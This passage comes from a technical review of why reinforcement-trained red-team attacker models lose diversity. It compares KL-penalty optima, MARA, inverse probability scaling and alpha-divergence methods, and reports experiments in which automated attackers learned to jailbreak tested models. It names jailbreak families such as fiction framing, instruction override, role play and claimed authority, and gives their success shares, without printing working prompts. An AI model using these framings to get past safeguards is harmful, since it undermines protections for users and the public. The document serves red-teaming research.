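The guarantee is stronger than it sounds for some prompts. Z cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward, so

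p(x) ≥ ref(x)·exp(−[r_max − r(x)]/β)

The exponential is 1 for a prompt that earns the highest reward, and the optimum gives that prompt at least as much probability as the reference model does. In the rows with equal rewards, training raises the probability of C from 0.02% to 0.9%, which makes C much easier to find.

For any lower reward, the floor falls exponentially as β shrinks. When the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and β is 0.01, perfect training satisfies the proof but makes C about ten million times harder to find than in the untrained reference model.

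The generator's objective also includes an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum with such a bonus, of weight η:

p(x) ∝ ref(x)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(x)/(β+η))

The entropy bonus introduces the exponent on ref(x), which flattens the reference model's distribution. The penalty alone cannot do this. If β and η are equal, and each family contains the same number of prompts, all equally likely within the family, the ratio 100:10:1 becomes about 10:3.2:1. Differences in reward still affect the target distribution exponentially.

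### A forward-KL penalty

Replacing KL(q‖ref) with the forward KL(ref‖q) encourages the attacker to cover more of the reference model's distribution, but not necessarily more of the attacks that work. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) separates the resulting objective into a reward term and a term for imitating the reference model. In the three-family example, the imitation term puts 97.8% of its weight on prompts that fail as attacks and 0.02% on family C.

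The optimum now has another form:

p(x) = β·ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Λ is the number, greater than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. If A, B and C earn equal rewards, they have the same denominator, so this penalty also preserves the ratio 100:10:1. The next table gives the optima for rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Failing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
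| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 96.1% | 3.5% | 0.13% | 0.2% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 90.0% | 0.20% | 0.010% | 9.8% |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.00045% | 0.000000002% | almost 0 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.020% | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

At a β of 0.1, the forward penalty leaves B and C with less than a tenth of the probability they have under the reverse penalty, and wastes one prompt in ten. At 0.01, the forward penalty gives better coverage than the reverse penalty, though B still gets only one prompt in 5,000. This is because the shares of B and C shrink roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty.

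This penalty does not produce a forward-KL fit because its gradient is different. A forward-KL fit to a fixed distribution h pushes up the probability of each prompt x with strength h(x)/q(x), while the penalised objective pushes with strength r(x) + β·ref(x)/q(x). For the two to agree, h would have to include the term r(x)·q(x), so it would change whenever the attacker did.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that a run can be labelled with the wrong KL direction. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that, like Tava's, compares each output with others from the same group, may have estimated the forward penalty when its designers meant to use the reverse one. In the published version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues hold that the penalty both shapes the target distribution and determines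 the implied divergence. This is a milder position than saying that the direction of KL does not matter.

### MARA

If the target distribution is the problem, a developer can specify a better one. The ratio formula shows when two prompts have equal probability at the optimum:

r(y) − r(x) = β·log[ref(x)/ref(y)]

In the example with a β of 0.1, B would need a reward 0.23 higher than A's to catch up with it, and C would need 0.46 more. GX-Chen and colleagues add these amounts automatically in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. For each batch of outputs, the algorithm

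1. finds the outputs whose reward reaches a chosen threshold;
2. picks the one that the reference model considers likeliest as the anchor, z;
3. changes the reward of every output x that reached the threshold to r(z) + β·log[ref(z)/ref(x)];
4. continues with ordinary training.

A good output that the reference model rarely produces therefore earns a bonus. With a threshold of 0.8, the new optimum gives A, B and C 33.3% each, whether their original rewards were equal or 1, 0.9 and 0.8. In the unequal case, a threshold of 0.85 would leave C out, and its share would be 0.07%.

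GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a language model with 3 billion parameters, asking it for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer received a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had preferred before this training. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and still got the format right.

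In theory, equal rewards should preserve the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s at the optimum, but any ordinary training run that settled on 2 reversed it. The target distribution cannot explain this reversal, so something in the training process must have contributed.

The other results are more modest. On open-ended questions, each trained model gave ten answers, and an automatic measure counted the distinct ones. The averages were 3.96 for GRPO, 4.14 for MARA with the reverse penalty and 4.62 for MARA with the forward penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. On a second measure, of how much the answers differed in meaning, MARA scored no higher than GRPO, and both scored below the untrained model.

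In drug design, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method in all four comparisons. In one, it found 6,834 rather than 6,569, but the number of molecules that differed substantially in structure fell from 67 to 59. In the other three, that number changed by at most one. Finding more molecules without finding more kinds of molecule is similar to finding more wordings of a known attack.

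This follows from MARA's definition, which equalises the probabilities of individual outputs and does not account for families. If A contained a hundred times as many working prompts as each of B and C, the optimum would give A 98% of the probability. MARA also has two problems specific to attackers. First, GX-Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to relaxing the KL penalty for high-reward samples, and this penalty also keeps successful prompts close to natural language. Second, MARA can only raise the reward of prompts that the attacker has already written, and a first batch of 1,536 prompts from the reference model would contain none from family C 74% of the time.

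*SAGE*, a method for training models to reason, also changes the target distribution, but does so by reshaping the reference model. It uses signals such as the model's uncertainty to encourage strategies that the model underuses.

### How following the reward narrows a model

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on maximising average reward, before any penalty enters. They analyse a model that has a separate score for each possible outcome, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

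d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i, its reward minus the current average. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, common outcomes gain on rare ones even when both earn the same.

In the three-family example with equal rewards, every family starts with an advantage of 0.978, but A's update is ten times as large as B's and a hundred times as large as C's. When the equations are solved up to the point where 99.8% of prompts succeed, A makes up 99.7% of prompts, B 0.075% and C 0.007%. At the KL-penalised optimum with the same success rate, B makes up 9.0% and C 0.9%. The path of training can therefore make B and C more than a hundred times rarer than they are at that optimum, even though all three families earn the same reward.

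When rewards are equal, average reward is the same however an attacker divides its successes among A, B and C, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse a structural consequence of the objective. The narrowing comes from maximizing average reward with ordinary gradient steps on softmax scores. The natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, would keep the ratio at 100:10:1 throughout.

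One of their experiments isolates the effect in a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, where 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training and then stopped reaching the one with fewer paths, so a lack of exploration did not cause this. An attack family that can be worded in more ways could be favored in the same way.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, report a related loss of variety in small models that learn to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, the variety of correct paths kept falling even after training accuracy had reached 100%. They show that with rewards of 0 and 1, this training is equivalent to supervised training on the correct paths the model has just generated, so a batch does not reinforce any correct path it happens to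 omit. Adding the penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

To fix this, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. This cancels the multiplier, so a distribution proportional to reward becomes a fixed point of training. With equal rewards, A, B and C would each get a third of the probability. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, they would get 37%, 33% and 30%. The algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency within a group of samples and sets a minimum for the estimate so that rare outcomes do not cause huge updates.

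They tested the method on three reasoning tasks where the complete set of valid answers is known, so coverage can be measured. The share of valid answers recovered rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% with the method on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. The gain depends on tuning. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% as the group size and floor varied, and the reported 44% comes from the best setting.

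The molecule results are harder to interpret. On the harder task, the method found 1,478 molecules that scored above 0.80, while the standard algorithm found one such molecule in 5,000 evaluations. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran the standard algorithm with reward functions from the same source, it needed about 1,400 evaluations to find a hundred such molecules. Much of the improvement may therefore come from an unusually weak baseline.

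To use inverse probability scaling on an attacker, a developer would first have to decide which prompts count as the same outcome. If each wording counts as a separate outcome and all sixteen prompts in a group are worded differently, each has a frequency of one sixteenth. The algorithm then multiplies every reward by the same number, and the balance between families of prompts does not change. The method therefore needs a classifier that sorts prompts into families, and it can only balance the families the classifier distinguishes.

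### Binary rewards

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards of exactly 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all zero-reward outputs removed. In the example, the filtered model assigns 90.1% to A, 9.0% to B and 0.9% to C. Lowering β does not narrow this target distribution, so on his account the problem is the difficulty of reaching it.

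His argument assumes misspecification, meaning that the model cannot represent the target distribution exactly. The developer must then accept an approximation, and as β shrinks, a slightly higher success rate outweighs any loss of variety.

When A, B and C all earn 1, a narrow attacker might write only A and never fail, while a broad one writes all three in the ratio 100:10:1 but sometimes fails. At a β of 0.1, the narrow attacker has the higher objective once the broad one fails on more than about 4.8% of its prompts. At a β of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.12% is enough. It is easy for a language model to repeat a few reliable prompts, but hard for it to write every working prompt in its proper proportion and nothing else. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple tests of success, standard language models cannot represent the filtered model.

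He illustrates the mechanism with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which succeed if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences succeed. The trained model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot check whether it matches the first. With a β of 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, where copying the previous symbol is enough to succeed. With a β of 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

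Dymetman attributes this collapse to reverse KL, because the same limited model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model. Minimising forward KL from the filtered model kept more of the valid sequences, but the success rate was only 39%, against 35% for the reference model. For a red team, this would mean more variety among the successes but about three failures in every five prompts.

Collapse can also happen without misspecification. When Dymetman let the model see both earlier symbols, the model could represent the filtered model, but it still collapsed when trained with a small β starting from the reference model. Starting instead from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, much as annealing does in variational inference.

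### Where the explanations conflict

GX-Chen et al. and Dymetman derive the same optimum but judge it by different standards. With equal rewards and a small β, both obtain shares of about 90%, 9% and 0.9%. Dymetman considers this ideal because it removes the failures and otherwise leaves the reference model unchanged. GX-Chen et al. consider it too concentrated because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability.

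In red-teaming, a family of prompts has to appear often enough for someone to notice it. A share of 0.9% gives about 14 prompts in a batch of 1,536, which is easily enough. But a fourth family with the same reward and a reference probability of two in ten million would get a share of 0.0009%, and would more likely than not be missing from 50,000 prompts.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum that a flexible model would reach with perfect training. Dymetman's main argument concerns a model that cannot reach that optimum, and Sinha and colleagues study how training proceeds without a penalty. All three problems could occur in the same attacker. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable does not apply to the penalised objective, because its optimum gives every outcome some probability. They are right, though,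 that the penalty opposes the pressure to narrow without removing it.

Blaming reverse KL, as Dymetman and Li and colleagues do, is therefore compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' warning about target distributions, but the two problems need different fixes. If B has a negligible share of the target distribution, matching that distribution more closely will not recover B. If B has a 9% share and the attacker writes it 0.075% of the time, the developer needs better optimisation or another divergence.

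None of these papers trained an attacker for red-teaming, but the formula for the optimum suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. For any prompt x, a developer can calculate

log q(x) − log ref(x) − r(x)/β

At the optimum, this value equals −log Z for every prompt. Relative to the target distribution for a β of 0.1, the attacker that reached 99.8% success by following reward alone generates prompts in B about 130 times too rarely compared with those in A, so the value would be 4.9 lower for B than for A. If the values matched and B was still rare, the target distribution would be at fault.

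The check requires at least one working prompt from B, which must come from a source other than the attacker, such as a human red team. It also requires accurate rewards, because with a β of 0.005, an error of one percentage point in a prompt's estimated success rate changes the value by 2.

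## How far do reward-trained attackers narrow in practice?

Early attackers could collapse almost completely. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write prompts for two larger models. One experiment rewarded the attacker when a classifier rated the reply toxic, and the other rewarded it when a classifier rated the reply false. A second reward term increased with the differences between the prompts in a batch.

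When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity term in their toxicity experiment, the attacker wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies was toxic, compared with an average of 31% with the term included. In the experiment on false statements, 61 of 100 prompts sampled without the term were identical.

In the first of these collapses, the attacker settles on prompts that never work, probably because training was unstable or the attacker exploited a flaw in the classifier that rewards it. Reverse KL predicts a different kind of collapse, in which an attacker keeps its most reliable exploits and drops the rest.

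### AdvGRPO

Recent attackers are larger, and many of their developers use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares each prompt with others for the same request. It turns the reward r_i of each prompt into an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the prompt's probability:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

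If one prompt in a group of sixteen succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. Training therefore reinforces a lone success strongly, and the advantage does not depend on whether successful prompts resemble one another.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a form of reward training they call AdvGRPO to train some attackers against a fixed model, GPT-4.1, and others in alternation with a model that was learning to resist them. Their strongest attacker, which could converse over several turns, succeeded on about 90% of the test requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public lists of harmful requests. But the attackers tended to settle on a few framings.

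The team tried to prevent this by controlling entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads probability over the next word fragment. They trained three single-turn attackers for 200 steps each. One had no entropy control, one earned a bonus when its entropy fell too low, and one used OPEFO, which rescales updates to keep entropy steady. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per request.

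| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that attackers without the bonus almost always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, attackers also used documentaries, screenplays and security training courses as pretexts, but they still wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Raising the maximum bonus by 50% made the attacks incoherent. The team attributes the narrow range of framings to the reward, which favours any framing that works reliably and gives the attacker no incentive to look for another.

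The comparison does not include an untrained attacker, so it does not show how much variety training removed. The attackers were also given instructions that described a strategy and were rewarded partly for following them, which may explain some of the uniformity. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but they did not try this.

### How much diversity the attackers lost

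Tava tried to reproduce and measure this narrowing, using two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the tested model. The reward depended only on success. There were three runs with different random seeds, each with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the tested model.

After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. A separate model, an encoder, converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning. If d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks for request b after u updates, then

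Diversity retention after u updates = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

A retention of 1 means that the attacks for a request are as spread out as those of the untrained attacker. Before the runs began, Tava decided to count an attacker as narrowed if the whole 95% interval around its retention fell below 0.75 while its attacks still worked.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
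| Retention after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at the last check. Diversity initially rose in two of them, with retention reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in run 2. A developer who checked at that point would have concluded that training was making the attacker more varied.

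About a fifth of the final loss is related to length, because longer attacks were closer together in meaning even before training and the trained attackers wrote longer ones. The intervals for the length-matched figures lie below 1 but extend above 0.75. Tava also stopped training after seeing that all three attackers had dropped below the threshold, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. A fourth run in a later study ended at 0.55, so the stopping rule is unlikely to have created the effect.

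Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families by matching each to the nearest of seven short descriptions. Multiplying the reported shares by the number of successes gives approximate counts. Both columns cover 13,824 attacks, pooled over the three runs.

| Attack family | Successes, first three updates | Successes, last three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 78 (14%) | 3,550 (63%) |
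| Change of format, such as a translation or list | 288 (53%) | 880 (16%) |
| Override of earlier instructions | 91 (17%) | 430 (8%) |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 56 (10%) | 620 (11%) |
| Role play | 21 (4%) | 120 (2%) |
| Disguised wording | 3 (0.6%) | 3 to 8 (0.1%) |
| Claimed authority | 4 (0.7%) | fewer than 3 (0.0%) |

Fiction became the dominant family, but four of the six other families also produced more successes late in training than early on, because the attacker had improved so much overall. A developer collecting examples would have found more working format changes at the end, even though their share had fallen by more than two thirds. Only the two families that had barely worked from the start were in real danger of disappearing.

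Runs 1 and 3 had almost the same retention, but their successes were distributed differently across families. After the last update, fiction made up 79% of the successes in run 1, while four families split the successes in run 3, with shares of 17% to 32%. An attacker can therefore lose over a third of its spread either by concentrating on one family or by writing more similar attacks within several.

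None of this shows a loss of failure modes. The untrained attackers broke only 4 to 6 of the 26 requests in eight attempts, and the trained ones broke all 26. The attackers also could not drop a failure mode, because training required sixteen attacks for every request on a fixed list. An attacker that chooses its own topics, like those of Perez and colleagues, could drop some.

*PIPETTE* comes closer to measuring coverage of attack families. The researchers used a language model to describe how each successful prompt injection worked, and condensed the descriptions into a list of strategies. They then scored how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker kept finding new strategies that other attackers also use, the score would rise as its successes accumulated. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 against one model and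 0.35 against another. For PISmith, it stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 training steps.

Both tools use GRPO and include features meant to encourage variety. PISmith's score fell even though its collection of strategies only grew, so the drop cannot mean that it lost strategies. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies crowded out rare ones when the list was condensed, so part of the plateau may come from how variety was measured. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreaking tools that spread an attack over several turns and likewise found the least variety in SEMA, whose training rewards only success.

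### Tracing the cause

The later study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looks for where in the training loop narrowing begins. It compares three new runs with the same seed. The first repeated the original procedure, the second kept the tested model frozen, and the third halved the attacker's learning rate. Each iteration included one attacker update.

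| | Original procedure | Frozen tested model | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner when the tested model stayed the same than when the tested model learned to resist, perhaps because nothing forced the attacker to abandon an approach that worked. By iteration 24 the difference had almost disappeared.

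The gap at iteration 12 is probably smaller than it looks. The original procedure and the frozen run were identical until after the second iteration, but their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The new run of the original procedure also narrowed unusually slowly. The three runs in the earlier study had a retention of 0.70 to 0.76 at the same stage, which would reduce the gap from 0.40 to between 0.20 and 0.26.

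Halving the learning rate mostly slowed both the rise in attack success and the loss of variety. At iteration 12, that attacker had kept nearly all its variety, but only 16% of its attacks worked. When it later succeeded 40% to 60% of the time, its average retention was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 for the original procedure and 0.64 to 0.68 for the frozen run in the same success range.

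Tava considers six possible causes, using records of every attack in the new runs and in the three earlier ones.

| Possible cause | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model adapts, so fewer attacks work | Narrowing came sooner with a frozen tested model | Not necessary; adaptation delayed narrowing by about six iterations |
| Some attacks succeed more often than others, even against a fixed model and judge | Attacks similar to earlier successes did better in every run | Present, but its source is unknown |
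| Each update reinforces the attacks that succeeded | Successes were less varied than attacks as a whole from the first iteration | Fits the records, but no experiment tested it directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks were as varied as the full set | Not a cause |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The half-rate run had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread | Not the main cause, though large updates may have given the frozen run a head start |
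| The measure responds to length or wording instead of strategy | Adjusting for length raised final retention by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The second and third causes could work together. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage was about the same whether or not the tested model had just been updated. It could reflect a preference of the judge, a weakness in the original tested model or the content of the attacks, and no person or second judge checked Tava's scores.

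Reinforcement would then turn a modest advantage into dominance. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the attacks as a whole. Training on them should produce a narrower set of attacks next time, and the successful attacks in that set should be narrower still.

In the last four iterations of the original procedure, 83% to 88% of training attacks began with the same four words. Around that time, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had nearly stopped using other openings even though they still worked about half the time. This may be partly because a language model generates the opening first, so an update raises or lowers the opening's probability according to the average success of the attacks that begin with it. A good attack with an unusual opening can therefore become less likely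 if most attacks with that opening fail.

The evidence for reinforcement is weaker at the level of attack families. If reinforcement were the main force, a family that was overrepresented among the successful attacks should gain share in the next iteration. The correlation between overrepresentation and gain in share was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). It was 0.30 to 0.65 in the new runs, but those had one seed each. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more even while attacks from the same family on the same request became more similar, with their average distance falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

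Groups with a single success, which GRPO rewards heavily, do not explain the decline either. They supplied roughly half of the positive advantage in the first three updates but less than a tenth in the last three, when the attackers were still narrowing.

### The role of the divergence

Tava's two studies and the AdvGRPO experiments did not vary the divergence. Their results can show that attackers narrow under the usual objective, but not that attackers would have stayed broader under a different one.

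The KL penalty was also very weak. When the attacker makes a token more probable than the reference model does, the penalty pushes back with a strength of at most β, which was 0.005 in Tava's runs. When half the attacks in a group succeed, the reward reinforces each success with a strength of 1, at least 200 times as much. Bullwinkel and colleagues set β to 0.1, twenty times Tava's value, and still found mostly thrillers and crime novels. This suggests a moderately stronger penalty would not be enough to prevent narrowing, although the rewards and tested models also differed.

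Even the direction of the penalty is less clear than its name implies. Both teams add this term to the loss for each word fragment:

ref/q − log(ref/q) − 1

Its average over samples from the attacker equals KL(q‖ref), the reverse KL. But training follows the slope of the term, which is

(1 − ref/q) × slope of log q

The term with the 1 averages to zero over samples from q, leaving −Σ ref × slope of log q, which is the slope of the forward KL, KL(ref‖q). The match is exact only at the start of each update, before the attacker moves away from the version that generated the samples. GX-Chen and colleagues warned about this mislabelling. The proof that training minimises reverse KL to a target distribution assumes a reverse penalty, so it applies to these attackers only loosely.

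The frozen run allows a rough test of whether the target distribution alone explains the narrowing. The tested model never changed during that run and always chose its most likely next token, so each prompt either always worked or never did. With such rewards and such a small β, the optimum under either penalty is close to Dymetman's filtered model, which keeps the untrained attacker's successful prompts in their original proportions.

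In the first twelve iterations of the frozen run, the spread among successful attacks was 79% to 92% of the spread among all attacks. That range includes the first iteration, when the attacker was still untrained. Perfect sampling from the optimum would therefore have given a retention of very roughly 0.8 to 0.9, but the run ended at 0.52. The estimate is crude because it relies on the few requests where the untrained attacker succeeded at least twice, but it suggests that the attacker became much narrower than its objective required.

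That would fit Sinha and colleagues' account, in which optimizing the average reward makes common outcomes crowd out rare ones. It would also fit the variational account, because reverse KL penalizes the attacker so little for dropping part of the target distribution that almost nothing pushes it to recover that part. Tava's version of GRPO weakens this pressure further. When all sixteen attacks on a request succeed, it discards the group, including the KL penalty, so an attacker that always succeeds with one approach gets no training signal to recover the others.

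A less crude test would compare log q(x) − log ref(x) − r(x)/β across attack families, but it requires the probabilities of the same prompts under the trained and untrained attackers. Tava did not collect these probabilities for fixed attacks before and after each update, and lists them among the measurements still needed to show whether reinforcement causes the narrowing.

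## What changes when forward KL or another divergence is used?

When Tava kept the tested model frozen, the attacker became narrower than its objective seemed to require. Another divergence might help there by penalising the attacker more heavily for the families it had dropped. Forward KL is the obvious candidate, but it requires samples from the target distribution, and a developer who had those would not need to train an attacker. Every practical method substitutes something else for those samples, and the results depend heavily on the substitute.

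### Between precision and coverage

Both KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(q‖p) = the average of f(q/p) over samples from p

Choosing f(t) = t·log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. The α-divergences that Margossian and colleagues ranked also belong to this family, and in another notation they are

D_α(q‖p) = [1 − Σ q(x)^α·p(x)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

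In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), the divergence approaches forward KL as α nears 0 and reverse KL as α nears 1. Margossian and colleagues use the opposite convention.

A low α favours coverage, and a high α favours precision, which for an attacker is the share of its prompts that succeed. The table shows how large this effect is for the three attack families when the target distribution is the filtered model. It compares the narrow attacker, which writes only prompts from family A and never fails, with the broad one, which keeps all three families in proportion but sometimes fails. The table gives the broad attacker's failure rate above which the narrow attacker has the lower divergence.

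| α | The narrow attacker wins if the broad one fails on more than |
|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | never wins |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.01% |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0% |

The last row is a problem for real language models, which give every text a nonzero probability. Dymetman points out that the reverse KL from such a model to the filtered model is always infinite, so nobody can use it to compare attackers. The standard objective avoids this because a β above zero leaves failing prompts a small share of the target distribution. Forward KL can use the filtered model directly.

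### Importance weights

Distributional policy gradients, or DPG, a method from 2019, minimises forward KL by importance sampling from the attacker's own prompts. With the filtered model as the target distribution, one update works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, and the judge marks the successes.
2. Each success gets the value ref(x)/q(x), and each failure gets 0.
3. The average of these values estimates Z, which here is the reference model's success rate.
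4. Dividing each value by Z gives the weight p(x)/q(x).
5. Training pushes each prompt's probability up or down in proportion to its weight minus 1.

The weights become unstable for long prompts because small mismatches between p and q multiply across tokens. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen prompts in a group have a weight of 1, and p makes each token of the last prompt 10% more probable than q does. If that prompt is 40 tokens long, its weight is 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and it supplies 75% of the group's total weight. At 100 tokens, its weight is about 13,800, and it supplies 99.9%. A better fit does not always solve this. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) warns that even an exact minimiser of either KL divergence can produce estimates with infinite variance.

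Khalifa and colleagues applied DPG to controlled text generation in 2020. They drew samples from a second copy of the model, which they updated only when its estimated divergence from the target distribution had improved. Go and colleagues extended the method to any f-divergence in 2023. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences and save memory by dropping the second copy. In their method, α-DPG, the number that takes the place of a reward is

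(p/q)^(1−α) − 1, with a cap of 10

Consider an attacker that has followed reward alone until A makes up 99.7% of its prompts and B only 0.075%. Before the cap, its prompts would get these values:

| α | Prompt in A | Prompt in B | Failing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 119 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.07 | 35 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0001 | 0.005 | −1 |

With α at 0.999, this is ordinary reward training. Prompts in A and B get almost the same value, and the only thing that matters is whether a prompt causes a failure. With a low α, a prompt in B gets a very large push, but only if the attacker writes one. Almost a third of batches of 1,536 prompts would contain no prompts from B. The cap then reduces both the 119 and the 35 to 10. Without the cap, Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable at an α of about 0.5 or below.

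The α-DPG experiments used theorem proving in Lean, where a computer checks each proof. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 10,000 problems and given 256 attempts at each of 200 others. Ordinary GRPO did better than the untrained model on a single attempt, but the untrained model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one theorem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. The model trained with an α of 0.25 solved the most problems within 256 attempts and still beat the untrained model on the first attempt. Models trained with an α of 0.995 or above matched the reward-trained models on the first attempt and usually kept more coverage.

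The divergence here is measured against a target distribution that stays the same as α varies, so this series is the cleanest evidence that the choice of divergence can affect coverage. The comparison with GRPO is less clean because the main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty. With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), GRPO avoided most of the damage to hard problems, as α-DPG did at α = 0.25, but it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts.

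Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, not the target distribution. They leave open whether a low α helps because it changes the optimum for a model with limited capacity or because it changes the path training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, the training path would explain at least part of the benefit.

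Solving a theorem at least once in 256 attempts corresponds to breaking a harmful request at least once, by any method. Tava's attackers learned to break all 26 test requests while their attacks grew more alike, so a gain on this measure need not mean more attack families. However, Kruszewski and colleagues found that models whose proofs used a wider range of known lemmas tended to solve more problems in 256 attempts and fewer on the first attempt.

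### A fixed set of reference answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids importance weights by estimating the divergence with samples from the reference model, which can be sampled directly. Its method, DPH-RL, collects these samples before training by having the untrained model answer each question eight times. Questions it answers correctly often enough (at least six times in the main experiment) go into a "near-perfect" set, each with a correct answer. The rest go into an exploration set. The model then trains for reward on the exploration set with no KL penalty, while a divergence term on the near-perfect set keeps it from forgetting the stored answers.

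With forward KL, that term is

KL(ref‖q) = average of log ref(x) − log q(x) over stored answers x

This amounts to supervised training on the stored answers. A second version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from q and from ref to an equal mixture of the two. It never exceeds log 2.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries, using questions from the same source as the Bird test set. Spider is a different SQL test, and the last column averages six mathematics tests on which the models had several attempts per problem.

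| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

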